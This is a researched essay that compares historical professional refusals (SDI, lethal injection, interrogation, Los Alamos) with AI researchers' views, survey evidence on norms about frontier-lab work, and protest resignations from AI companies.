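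The poll and the pledge need not conflict, since a physicist could think the research worth doing and still not want officials to count her as a supporter. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, unintentionally strengthened the case for refusing grants when he told senators that he was not particularly interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research. If critics can't get grants, a grant is better evidence that its holder approves.

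Jack Ruina shared the signers' worries about SDI's goals but urged caution about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). About a hundred scientists also formed a group to support the programme. A public refusal tends to draw public replies, and outsiders may learn from them only that experts disagree. Visible disagreement still helped the physicists who refused, because SDI officials had been suggesting that their opponents were outside the scientific mainstream.

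### Doctors in the execution chamber

Lethal injection looks like a medical procedure, and by 2013 it was almost the only method of execution used in the United States (Boehnlein, *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?*, 2013). In 1994, Human Rights Watch described doctors advising states on the drugs and examining prisoners' veins. The American Medical Association has told doctors since 1980 not to take part in executions. Its current opinion, *Capital punishment*, leaves views on the death penalty to each doctor's conscience but rules out causing a prisoner's death or helping anyone else to cause it.

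The association made the argument about legitimacy in a brief to the Supreme Court, saying that society wants to believe capital punishment is "now somehow scientific—nearly antiseptic", that this delusion makes it easier to end a life, and that medicine should have no part in it (Henry, in *AMA to Supreme Court*). The American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists, was more worried about harm to medicine. In *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014), it insists that patients should never confuse the death chamber with the operating room. Even doctors who don't care about prisoners can support a ban on that ground, because a colleague who helps with executions may frighten their own patients.

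Refusal had its most dramatic effect in California, where the state was about to execute Michael Morales for murder in February 2006. Logs showed that six of the last eight prisoners executed there were still breathing when technicians injected a paralysing drug, so they may have been conscious as they suffocated (Gawande, 2006, *When Law and Ethics Collide*). A federal judge therefore ordered the state to have an anaesthesiologist present. The American Medical Association's ethics council protested that he had disregarded doctors' obligations (*Group wants ban on role of physician in executions*).

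Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend despite the association's ban. They withdrew hours before the scheduled execution, when they learned that they might have to intervene if Morales woke up or seemed to be in pain. The judge then offered the state another method, which required a licensed professional to inject the drug. The state could not find one in time, so it called off the execution, and California has not executed anyone since.

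Two people could stop the execution because a judge had made an anaesthesiologist legally necessary and the state had no substitute ready. They were not solely responsible for what followed, since litigation over California's procedure went on for years and the governor declared a moratorium in 2019.

A judge in Missouri made a similar order later in 2006. The state wrote to nearly 300 anaesthesiologists, and none agreed to help. An appeals court then ruled that Missouri did not need an anaesthesiologist, and executions resumed in 2009. In North Carolina, where the law required a doctor to attend executions, the state medical board announced in January 2007 that it might discipline any who took part. The state had executed 27 people between 2000 and 2006 but executed nobody over the next eight years. But in 2009 North Carolina's supreme court took away the board's power to punish those doctors,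 so the later part of the pause must have had other causes, including lawsuits over race and over the execution procedure.

In 2010 the Board of Anesthesiology adopted the American Medical Association's position as its own rule, and warned that it could revoke the certificate of any member who took part in a lethal injection. According to KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections*, no professional group had threatened so heavy a penalty before; an anaesthesiologist without a certificate cannot work in most hospitals. Soon afterwards Corrections1 reported that the board had not disciplined anyone but that its rule was already having a chilling effect. One anaesthesiologist, who had advised prison officials on doses, said the rule would certainly deter him or her. None of the rule's critics would give their names.

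Even so, American states executed 46 people in 2010 and 43 in each of the next two years. About half of the 35 states with the death penalty did not require a doctor to be present. The Supreme Court had approved Kentucky's procedure in 2008, although the people who inserted the needles there were not doctors. Some states passed laws declaring that an execution is not medical practice, which made it harder for licensing boards to punish anyone who took part. Many states kept the identities of their execution teams secret.

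Doctors who secretly helped with executions gave states their skills but not the use of their good names. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande found 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions, but most of those who do this work were hard to identify and reluctant to talk, even anonymously (*Is Participation in Executions Ethical for Medical Professionals?*). With so much of the work hidden, their colleagues probably didn't come to see it as normal. Officials could still say that a doctor had been present, which might have reassured the public even if the doctor wasn't named. A ban that drives people into hiding may therefore be better at protecting a norm among doctors than at preventing the state from appearing respectable.

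Drug companies probably caused the states more trouble. The only American maker of the usual anaesthetic stopped producing it in 2009, Britain blocked exports for executions, and in 2011 the Danish firm Lundbeck acted to stop its drug being used in them. States spent years looking for substitutes, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. States still executed more than 40 people in 2025.

*Lethal Injection and Physicians* acknowledges that some doctors who take part say they are preventing needless pain, but it rejects their conclusion. California's logs suggest that these doctors have a point, as does the case in which the American Medical Association filed its brief. Russell Bucklew, a prisoner in Missouri, had blood-filled tumours and said that an injection would make him choke on his own blood. He asked to die by gas instead. His expert witness, the anaesthesiologist Joel Zivot,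 believed that medical ethics forbade him to say which method would hurt less, and the association took the same position in its brief. In 2019 the Court ruled against Bucklew by five votes to four, because he had not shown that gas would be significantly less painful. It did not mention the brief. Zivot's testimony on that question might not have changed the outcome, but his refusal meant that Bucklew's case lacked his expert's comparison of the two methods.

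A doctor's presence does not guarantee an easy death, however. In 2014 a doctor took part in Oklahoma's execution of Clayton Lockett, who died 43 minutes after it began. Two ethicists made another argument against decertification, that private medical groups may censure or expel doctors who help with executions, but a certifying body goes too far if it ends their careers (The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011)).

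### Psychologists and interrogation

Psychologists had a similar argument about interrogating prisoners in the "war on terror". After the September 2001 attacks, the military used psychologists to advise interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, and two psychologists working for the CIA devised the agency's harshest methods, including waterboarding. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association decided that members could ethically advise interrogators. Most of the task force's voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies. The association said psychologists would help keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective, much as people now argue that safety researchers keep AI companies careful.

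Opponents replied that psychologists made abusive interrogations look legitimate, and the government's own legal memos support them. In 2002 and 2005 Justice Department lawyers approved the CIA's methods after concluding that they would not cause suffering severe enough to count legally as torture. The lawyers based this partly on psychologists' assessments of the likely harm and on plans for medical staff to monitor the prisoners. The records of SDI and lethal injection show no link this direct between a profession's involvement and an official decision. But the Justice Department lawyers were looking for grounds to approve the methods, and might have found others if no psychologist had been available.

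When one profession refused, the government could also turn to another. In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part directly in interrogations. Within weeks the Pentagon said it would rely on psychologists instead. The psychiatrists had avoided direct involvement, but their refusal increased demand for psychologists, whose profession was still willing to take part.

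In 2008 members of the American Psychological Association voted 8,792 to 6,157 for a proposal from fellow members to bar psychologists from working at sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or for a human rights group. The association did little to enforce the ban. In July 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer it had hired to investigate, reported that some of its officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep its ethics rules loose. He thought they mainly wanted to win favour with the department, which employed many psychologists. Several people he criticised rejected his findings and sued.

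The association's council voted 157 to 1 that August to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. A retired army colonel who had served at Guantánamo cast the one vote against. By the end of the year the military had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with prisoners there, citing the new rules.

The ban changed what the military did, but by then the military lost little by complying. President Obama had ended the CIA's programme in January 2009, and Guantánamo held only about 100 prisoners when the psychologists withdrew. The policy also kept military psychologists from treating prisoners, so some of the people it was meant to protect lost a possible source of care. A refusal in 2005 might have affected far more interrogations, but it would also have given the military a much stronger reason to find substitutes.

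### Anthropologists and the Human Terrain System

From 2007 the US Army's Human Terrain System sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan with combat brigades to explain local society to commanders. In October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association disapproved of the programme. The board feared that the researchers could not get free consent from people in a war zone and that their information might help the army choose targets. It also thought that they would make anthropologists everywhere look like spies. A separate group circulated a pledge not to take part in counterinsurgency.

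Few anthropologists joined. The army hired people from other fields, and the programme ran until 2014 and cost more than $700 million. It ended as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, after years of complaints about waste and poor management, so there is little reason to think that the anthropologists' refusal ended it. They may have largely kept their discipline from being associated with the programme. They had no power to do more, because people can do this kind of research without a licence.

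### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat refused alone. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he heard that the Germans had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience.

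The authorities let Joseph Rotblat leave Los Alamos on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why. He said that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was also true. His colleagues therefore could not take his departure as a judgement on the bomb, and the project lost one physicist out of hundreds. In Granovetter's threshold model, people join in an action once they see enough others doing it, so a refusal that Rotblat's colleagues didn't know about could not prompt them to refuse too.

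An open resignation might not have led others to leave either. In his 1985 account, Rotblat recalled that most of his colleagues were not bothered by moral scruples. Some were curious to find out whether the bomb would work. A few shared his doubts but feared for their careers, and an open departure might have helped them. Rotblat did become an example, but too late to affect whether anyone built the first bomb. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

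### What gave the refusals force

Scarce skills mattered less than one might expect. The physics professors who turned down SDI had rare expertise, but the programme could do without them. Anaesthesiologists are far more numerous, yet two of them could halt an execution because a judge had required the state to have one. That power lasted only as long as courts and legislators left such requirements in place.

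Some AI researchers are hard to replace, as their pay suggests, but no law requires any of them to approve a model before a company releases it. If a legislature required the signature of a qualified independent evaluator, a small group of evaluators could cause a company serious trouble by refusing to sign. The company would have a strong reason to lobby for a looser definition of "qualified".

Doctors and psychologists could enforce their norms through licensing and certification. The psychologists' association could not revoke licences itself, but many state boards base their rules on its ethics code, so the military had to take its ban seriously. The anaesthesiologists' board controlled a certificate that its members needed for ordinary hospital work, so anyone who helped with an execution for a modest fee risked losing their career. AI researchers need no comparable licence or certificate.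 The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members, but nobody needs to belong to it to work at Google DeepMind.

Professional bodies also don't always side with those who refuse. For ten years the psychologists' association did more to help its members take part in interrogations than to stop them, and the majority in a 2008 member vote could not change that. If AI researchers had a comparable body today, people at frontier companies would have a large say in it. It might well decide that capabilities work was ethical if the company also employed a safety team.

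A norm of refusal is easier to sustain in medicine than in AI research for two further reasons. Doctors swear to help patients, so the claim that they should not kill doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the death penalty. Most doctors also lose nothing by refusing, because few would ever be asked to help with an execution. AI researchers have no shared oath, and capabilities work is the field's ordinary work, so a norm against it would require many of them to give up the career they trained for.

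AI researchers could quickly organise a public pledge to refuse capabilities work at frontier companies. In 2018 more than 2,000 people, many of them AI researchers, promised not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Few of them were likely to build such weapons anyway, so the promise required little sacrifice. Refusing capabilities work would require more, so the pledge would be more informative. If 57 percent of the faculty in leading departments signed, outsiders would learn that many experts objected, but if only 5 percent did, the pledge would publicly fail and a company could fairly say that the field was on its side.

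Of all these cases, the SDI pledge is the closest to what AI researchers could do now, since its signers had no licence to protect and their sponsor had plenty of other applicants. But Congress voted on SDI's budget every year, which gave the physicists a regular chance to persuade the people who paid for it. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. Researchers who wanted to slow these companies through politics would have to persuade legislators to pass a new law, which is much harder than getting Congress to trim a budget it was already inclined to trim.

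The difference also affects whose refusal matters. A list of famous physicists could impress senators who knew no physics. A frontier company's investors can see whether its products sell, so they are less likely to care that a professor has turned down a job. Future recruits may care more, but none of these cases offers good evidence about them. The campaigners counted signatures and the sponsors counted applicants, and nobody seems to have tracked whether a supervisor's refusal changed where students went to work.

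### Refusals that people have forgotten

These refusals are also unusual. Historians and journalists remember a boycott with thousands of signers or a man who won a Nobel Prize. They have written much less about Franco Rasetti, a physicist who had worked closely with Enrico Fermi. Rasetti declined on moral grounds to join the wartime atomic project and later became an expert on fossils. Most refusals probably leave even less trace, so anyone who judges from famous cases will tend to overestimate what refusing achieves.

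The same bias can affect the numbers within a case. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that 545 of 1,051 British scientists had signed a version of the SDI pledge by November 1986. But those 1,051 worked in departments where the pledge's promoters had distributed it. If the promoters began with departments where they had friends, that share is weak evidence of how British scientists in general felt.

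One proposal from the same years failed, and it is known only because a reporter was present. At an American Physical Society meeting in April 1986, Charles Schwartz of Berkeley called for physicists around the world to withdraw gradually from all work that contributed to the arms race. Physics Today reported that the audience heard him with "more-or-less friendly tolerance" and showed more interest in his suggestion that somebody collect data on civilian jobs. Schwartz had signed the SDI pledge along with thousands of others, but no comparable movement followed when he went further and announced that he would no longer teach courses for physics majors (Sojourners' *Defying the Laws of Physics*).

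Some successful refusals are missing too. If an official drops a plan because the first few scientists she approaches all say no, there may be no programme to study. For a fairer sample, a historian could list every military research programme that sought university partners in a given decade, including those that never got beyond a proposal, and then find out who turned each one down. The list would have to come from the sponsors' files, since people who decline a private approach seldom say so publicly.

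## What surveys of AI researchers, employees and students show

People who quietly turn down a job, or silently disapprove of a friend's new one, might admit it in an anonymous survey. Measuring norms would require asking researchers whether they think capabilities work at a frontier AI company is acceptable, what they believe their colleagues think, and whether they would say their own view aloud. Existing surveys mostly cover how dangerous AI is and how fast companies should develop it. The answers reflect private opinions of the technology, which people can easily mistake for evidence about norms.

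### What researchers think of the pace

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 percent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced models, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the present pace. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) writes that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

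It probably has, but a sample of 103 can't establish that most researchers want a slowdown. Even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could be slightly under half. Only about 22 were in North America, where the best-known frontier companies have most of their staff.

Almost half of the respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose deliberate misuse by people, and 20.4 percent chose AI systems pursuing goals their designers didn't intend. Someone who worries mainly about misuse may want strict laws on who can use a model but see nothing wrong with building it. Hubinger and Marks want more caution and still work at Anthropic, so support for slowing down doesn't reliably show what a researcher thinks of a colleague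 who joins a frontier company.

Larger surveys from 2025 found less alarm. University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes what they wrote about their concerns. Malicious use, the most common concern, appeared in only 10.6 percent of the answers, and most respondents were not preoccupied with extinction. But people tend to answer open questions with whatever comes to mind first, so a researcher who wrote about fraud may also fear a catastrophe. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent favoured pushing ahead.

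*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers, including seven at frontier companies and four who had left one. Most saw serious risks in using AI to automate AI research, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could go on improving themselves. With so few people, the counts are weak evidence of how common these views are, but they show that some of the people doing the work share the critics' fears.

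The best-known older survey has a different weakness, a low response rate. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and half put the chance at 5 percent or more. About 20,000 people were invited, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 took part, so about 86 percent did not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific society, was among those who declined, and he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it worded the question in four ways and got similar answers to each. That is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it doesn't address the people who, like Dietterich, objected to the whole approach and never answered.

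Surveys about military work have come closer to asking whether a job is acceptable. In a survey published in 2021 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, machine learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses such as logistics. A question about "working at OpenAI" could likewise miss a large difference between views of safety and capabilities jobs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most of the AI professionals it surveyed felt neutral or positive about Pentagon-funded work. This is much less hostility than the protests at Google over a Pentagon contract might suggest, and people who protest may not be typical of those who answer surveys.

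### What the public thinks

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 45 to 51 percent, depending on the country, thought AI was already advanced enough and wanted a pause, while 31 to 40 percent wanted companies to continue. More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

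The poll began five days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, so some of the alarm may have been temporary. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, thinks Americans have come to believe what AI companies' leaders say about the danger. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, writes that the public regards researchers' warnings as genuine. She also quotes European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who argued that if the people developing the technology are clear about it, politicians should be too.

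This complicates the idea that respectable employees reassure outsiders. Von der Leyen treated the builders' expertise as a reason to believe their warnings, so an employee's standing can lend credibility to what she says about the work as well as to her employer. But the poll asked about the technology, and someone who wants a pause may still be impressed by a neighbour who works at Google DeepMind. Pollsters would have to describe a career choice to respondents to find out what they infer from it.

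### Who stays silent, and towards whom

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a communications firm. In the survey, 82 percent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent said they feared losing shares. Yet 72 percent said they would support a pause in developing AI's capabilities.

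The question covered any concern about safety, capability or accuracy, although headlines described these people as silent about safety. The 82 percent would include an engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot sometimes gets prices wrong, as well as one who kept quiet about fearing a catastrophe. "AI worker" could also include someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic unless many of the respondents work at frontier companies. Workers in hospitals and banks keep quiet in meetings too, so no one can call the figure high without comparing it with other industries.

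The agency sells help with public communication, so it also stood to benefit from the finding that many respondents said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. This is no reason to think it made anything up, but a firm that publishes a survey to attract attention has a strong incentive to choose broad questions and lead with the largest number.

Even taken at face value, the survey is about fear of employers. Workers who expect to be blacklisted or to lose their shares may know that their colleagues agree with them. Widespread silence alongside 72 percent support for a pause could produce pluralistic ignorance, but the figures don't show whether it has, because they don't include what respondents thought the others believed.

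Coxon's resignation provides some evidence that some employees did know about their colleagues' fears. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (Isaac and Conger) quotes messages from a group chat of Anthropic employees that the New York Times had seen. One employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was now public. These employees had shared their fears with each other but kept them from outsiders. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) had described private concern at the companies two and a half years earlier.

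However, a group chat collects people who already get along, and colleagues outside it may not know what its members think. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who said people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. If so, students, journalists and politicians were the most likely to misjudge opinion inside the companies, because they saw thousands of people doing the work and heard few of their doubts. John Schulman, a prominent AI researcher, seems to have had this problem in mind when he signed the July petition. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the site that hosts the petition, he said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

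The employees in the chat agreed that the technology was dangerous. Nobody in these reports seems to have raised the much more awkward subject of whether the employees thought it wrong for their colleagues to stay.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey in which AE Studio, a technology company, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and their guesses about one another's. They rated statements of the form "I think X", and later "I think the community believes X", on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

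The respondents were good at predicting which research topics their colleagues found promising, but they wrongly expected the community to say that alignment research and advancing AI's capabilities were mutually exclusive. Most respondents disagreed with that claim, and most also rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work if it had some chance of advancing capabilities.

This is the closest thing to evidence of pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers. People overestimated how strict their colleagues were, whereas critics of the companies would expect them to underestimate it. If the same is true of jobs, a safety researcher may be turning down offers to avoid disapproval that hardly anyone feels. When a respected colleague then joins Anthropic, this may correct others' mistaken beliefs about the norm by showing them that the community was already more tolerant than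 they thought.

It would be rash to conclude much more than that. Alignment research with a side effect on capabilities is very different from a job making models more powerful, and more than 60 percent of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They had also volunteered after seeing a post on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, partly because each eligible response earned a $40 donation to charity. AE Studio compared their guesses about the whole community with the views of those who volunteered, so if stricter researchers ignored the survey, the guesses might have been right about the community even though they didn't match the sample.

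Others have noticed the same uncertainty without measuring it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 set of interviews with safety experts, found the field more divided than outsiders might think, and noted that many opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at the companies. More recently, CaML, a research group that polls people who work on alignment, wrote that the people it had talked to had very different impressions of where the community stood.

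### Off-the-record interviews

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has had hour-long conversations with researchers at frontier companies about what they expect from AI, and she described the results in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Some of the researchers were friends and others were strangers. All spoke off the record, which probably made them more candid but means nobody else can check what they said.

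Nearly all the people Sun asked had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. They expected many jobs to disappear within a few years. She said it was not uncommon for researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 percent. When she asked why they built it anyway, they gave the reasons insiders also give in public, that the benefits would be enormous and that somebody was bound to build it. Many also wanted some of the money for themselves.

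A researcher who thinks the technology is inevitable can find the work alarming without thinking it wrong to take part. Asking researchers only whether the work is dangerous would therefore not show whether they object to people doing it.

Sun's account also suggests that joining an AI company can become common for reasons that have little to do with approval. A friend doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI companies and had chosen dissertation topics to suit those jobs. If the friend's estimate is right, that is a strong descriptive norm. But many young people told Sun they feared belonging to a "permanent underclass" if they didn't own part of a leading company before machines took over most work. She thinks this fear is often half a joke but still influences where people apply. Classmates who all shared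 it would make the same choice even if none of them sought the others' approval.

Attitudes to people who worry about AI vary widely within the same city. Among start-up founders and investors, Sun said, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down, and she suspects it puts impressionable people off safety work. The word has less force at the frontier companies, where many people share those worries. Technical safety research has high status there, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. She was much harsher about people who do journalism or policy advocacy while working for an AI company, and said that others rightly see them as shills. The same employer might therefore improve an engineer's reputation and destroy a policy analyst's, and a survey that grouped all of a company's jobs together would average these effects.

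### Students

Many students now dislike AI. Graduates booed it at ceremonies in 2026, and Gallup's polling of Generation Z that year found more anger about AI and less excitement than the year before. American undergraduates are also turning away from computer science. These trends don't necessarily mean that working at an AI company is becoming shameful.

Fear of unemployment explains all of this at least as well. A graduate who expects AI to take the job she trained for has reason to boo a speaker who praises AI, whatever she thinks of the people who build it. Somebody choosing a degree may avoid computer science because companies have stopped hiring junior programmers. Gallup asked about feelings towards AI, and a student who is angry about AI may still admire or envy a friend who gets an offer from OpenAI.

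The same fear may help the companies recruit. The young people who told Sun about a permanent underclass were anxious about AI, and they responded by applying to AI companies. If their attitude is typical, applications could rise along with the anxiety measured in polls.

Enrolment figures could help to separate the two causes if universities reported them by type of course. Students who feared for their jobs would avoid ordinary programming courses, and some would move to courses on building AI models because that work pays the most, while students who thought building AI models was shameful would avoid those courses in particular. If students applied less to frontier companies but still applied to other software firms, that would be better evidence of stigma than any change in the total number of computer scientists.

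Students at elite universities don't seem especially frightened by AI either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, compared with 70 percent of 1,001 American voters in 2023. The two groups differ too much to compare closely, and attitudes have probably changed since. But students at universities where the companies recruit may be less worried than the general public, and polls of a whole generation would not show that.

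### The survey nobody has published

The classic study of pluralistic ignorance offers a template. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published surveys of Princeton students about drinking on campus. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 132 students used an 11-point scale to rate their own comfort with drinking and then the average student's. They consistently rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves. In a second study, of 242 students, Prentice and Miller varied which rating came first, in case the first answer influenced the second, and found the same pattern.

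For AI jobs, "comfortable" would be the wrong word. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), which surveyed doctoral researchers about using AI tools, warns that comfort may reflect familiarity or confidence as well as a judgement that something is legitimate. A student might feel uncomfortable about joining OpenAI because she expects long hours. A survey of a university department could instead ask:

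- Is it acceptable for someone in your field to take a job making AI models more capable at a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind?
- Out of every ten people in this department, how many do you think would answer that it is acceptable?
- How many of the ten do you think would take such a job if they received an offer?
- Several colleagues are congratulating someone who has just accepted such a job. If you thought it was wrong, would you say so to any of them?

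Asking the same questions about a safety job would show whether people distinguish between the two. Paying for accurate guesses, as the researchers did in Riyadh, would discourage careless answers.

The combination of answers matters more than any one of them. The figures below are invented.

| Think the job is unacceptable | Average guess of that share | Would say so | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
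| 65% | 30% | 10% | Pluralistic ignorance: most disapprove and think they are in a minority |
| 65% | 65% | 10% | People know that most disapprove, but keep quiet for other reasons |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | People overestimate disapproval, as AE Studio's respondents may have |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | People judge each other correctly and speak freely |

A survey can easily find by accident that people underestimate the size of a majority. People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near half. In a department where 90 percent disapproved, the average of such guesses would be far too low, even though nobody had concluded that the majority approved. The evidence for pluralistic ignorance is much stronger if most people are wrong about which view the majority holds.

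A survey that nearly everyone in a small department answered would be more useful than one of thousands of volunteers. If 24 of the department's 30 members replied and 15 of those disapproved, the share of the department that disapproved would be between 50 and 70 percent, whatever the other six thought. Members' guesses would also be about the same 30 people, which avoids the weakness in AE Studio's comparison. Researchers do answer questions of this general kind. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 525 AI researchers took part in an experiment in which they imagined working at a technology company whose model had feelings.

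Company employees might not trust a promise of anonymity, particularly if they fear losing their shares. A list experiment would protect them better. Half the employees would see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I think it is wrong to do capabilities work here". Averages of 1.8 and 2.3 would mean that about half the staff held that view, without showing which employees did. With 500 people in each group, the estimate could easily be out by 12 percentage points. That would be precise enough for a company with thousands of employees, but a laboratory of 30 would have to rely on its staff trusting the promise of anonymity.

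## Resignations and employee letters at AI companies

Much of what outsiders know about doubts inside AI companies comes from employees who resign in protest or sign open letters, giving up the protection of an anonymous survey. If joining a company makes its work look more acceptable, leaving in protest should make it look less so. But a protester usually explains at length what is wrong, while most recruits announce a new job in a line or two, so the public may respond more to the protester's explanation than to the departure.

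### How much one departure reveals

A resignation can be strong evidence if the observer had that particular person in mind beforehand. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is careful. She also thinks that a researcher she respects has a 1 percent chance of resigning in protest if the company is careful and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. If he resigns in protest, she should lower her estimate that the company is careful to about 17 percent.

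News reports are different, because journalists write about whoever happens to resign. Suppose the company has 3,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in protest if the company is careful and a 5 in 1,000 chance if it is careless. Even a careful company has a 95 percent chance of at least one protest resignation, and a careless one is almost certain to have one. Someone who thinks the company is 50 percent likely to be careful, and hears only that a researcher has quit in protest, should lower her estimate to 49 percent. She would learn much more from the number of protest resignations, since she should expect about three from a careful company and 15 from a careless one.

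Published counts are too loose to show how many people have left AI companies over safety concerns. In February 2026, CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers and executives sounding the alarm as they left. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) included two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI who had quit within 24 hours of each other, although their reasons may have been unrelated to safety. That September, Nikitas's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (2026) listed nine scientists besides Jacob Coxon who had resigned with warnings. Nine is a small number for companies that have employed thousands, but such lists leave out anyone who had the same fears and left quietly.

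### The departures compared

The best-known departures differ in almost every way that might affect how people respond. The view counts below come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Who left | Role | Main stated reason | Known financial cost | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Eminent scientist | To speak freely about AI's risks | None reported | Gave a newspaper interview |
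| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly | Risked his vested shares but kept them | Not reported |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of a safety team | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | None reported | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | "The world is in peril" | None reported | About 1 million in 48 hours |
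| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher | Advertising, and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users | None reported | Wrote a newspaper essay |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Capabilities researcher | Companies are racing towards superintelligence | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares | More than 100 million |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Head of safety reports | A careless company culture | None reported | Wrote a magazine essay |

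Coxon, whom hardly anyone had heard of, reached by far the largest audience, even though Hinton was one of the most famous scientists in the field and Leike and Sharma had both led teams. Eminence therefore doesn't explain who attracted attention. Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, though the comparison is rough because the counts cover different lengths of time and one person can view a post repeatedly.

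Some people who left one frontier company soon joined or founded another. Leike's move to Anthropic was both a criticism of OpenAI and an endorsement of its closest rival. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in the same month and started a company to build superintelligence. Coxon also left OpenAI for Anthropic, in 2026, because he thought it more cautious. Moves like these may change which company people think well of without lowering their opinion of the industry.

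Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI is the clearest early case of someone risking money to be able to speak. In a statement quoted by the New York Post (2024), he said he left because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". OpenAI had made departing staff sign an agreement not to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, but he kept his shares in the end, according to the Chinese site Huxiu, which summarised New York Magazine's interviews with him and seven other former employees of AI companies. OpenAI dropped the policy in May 2024 after reporters revealed it. People who left later could therefore criticise the company at less risk, so their criticism showed less about how strongly they felt.

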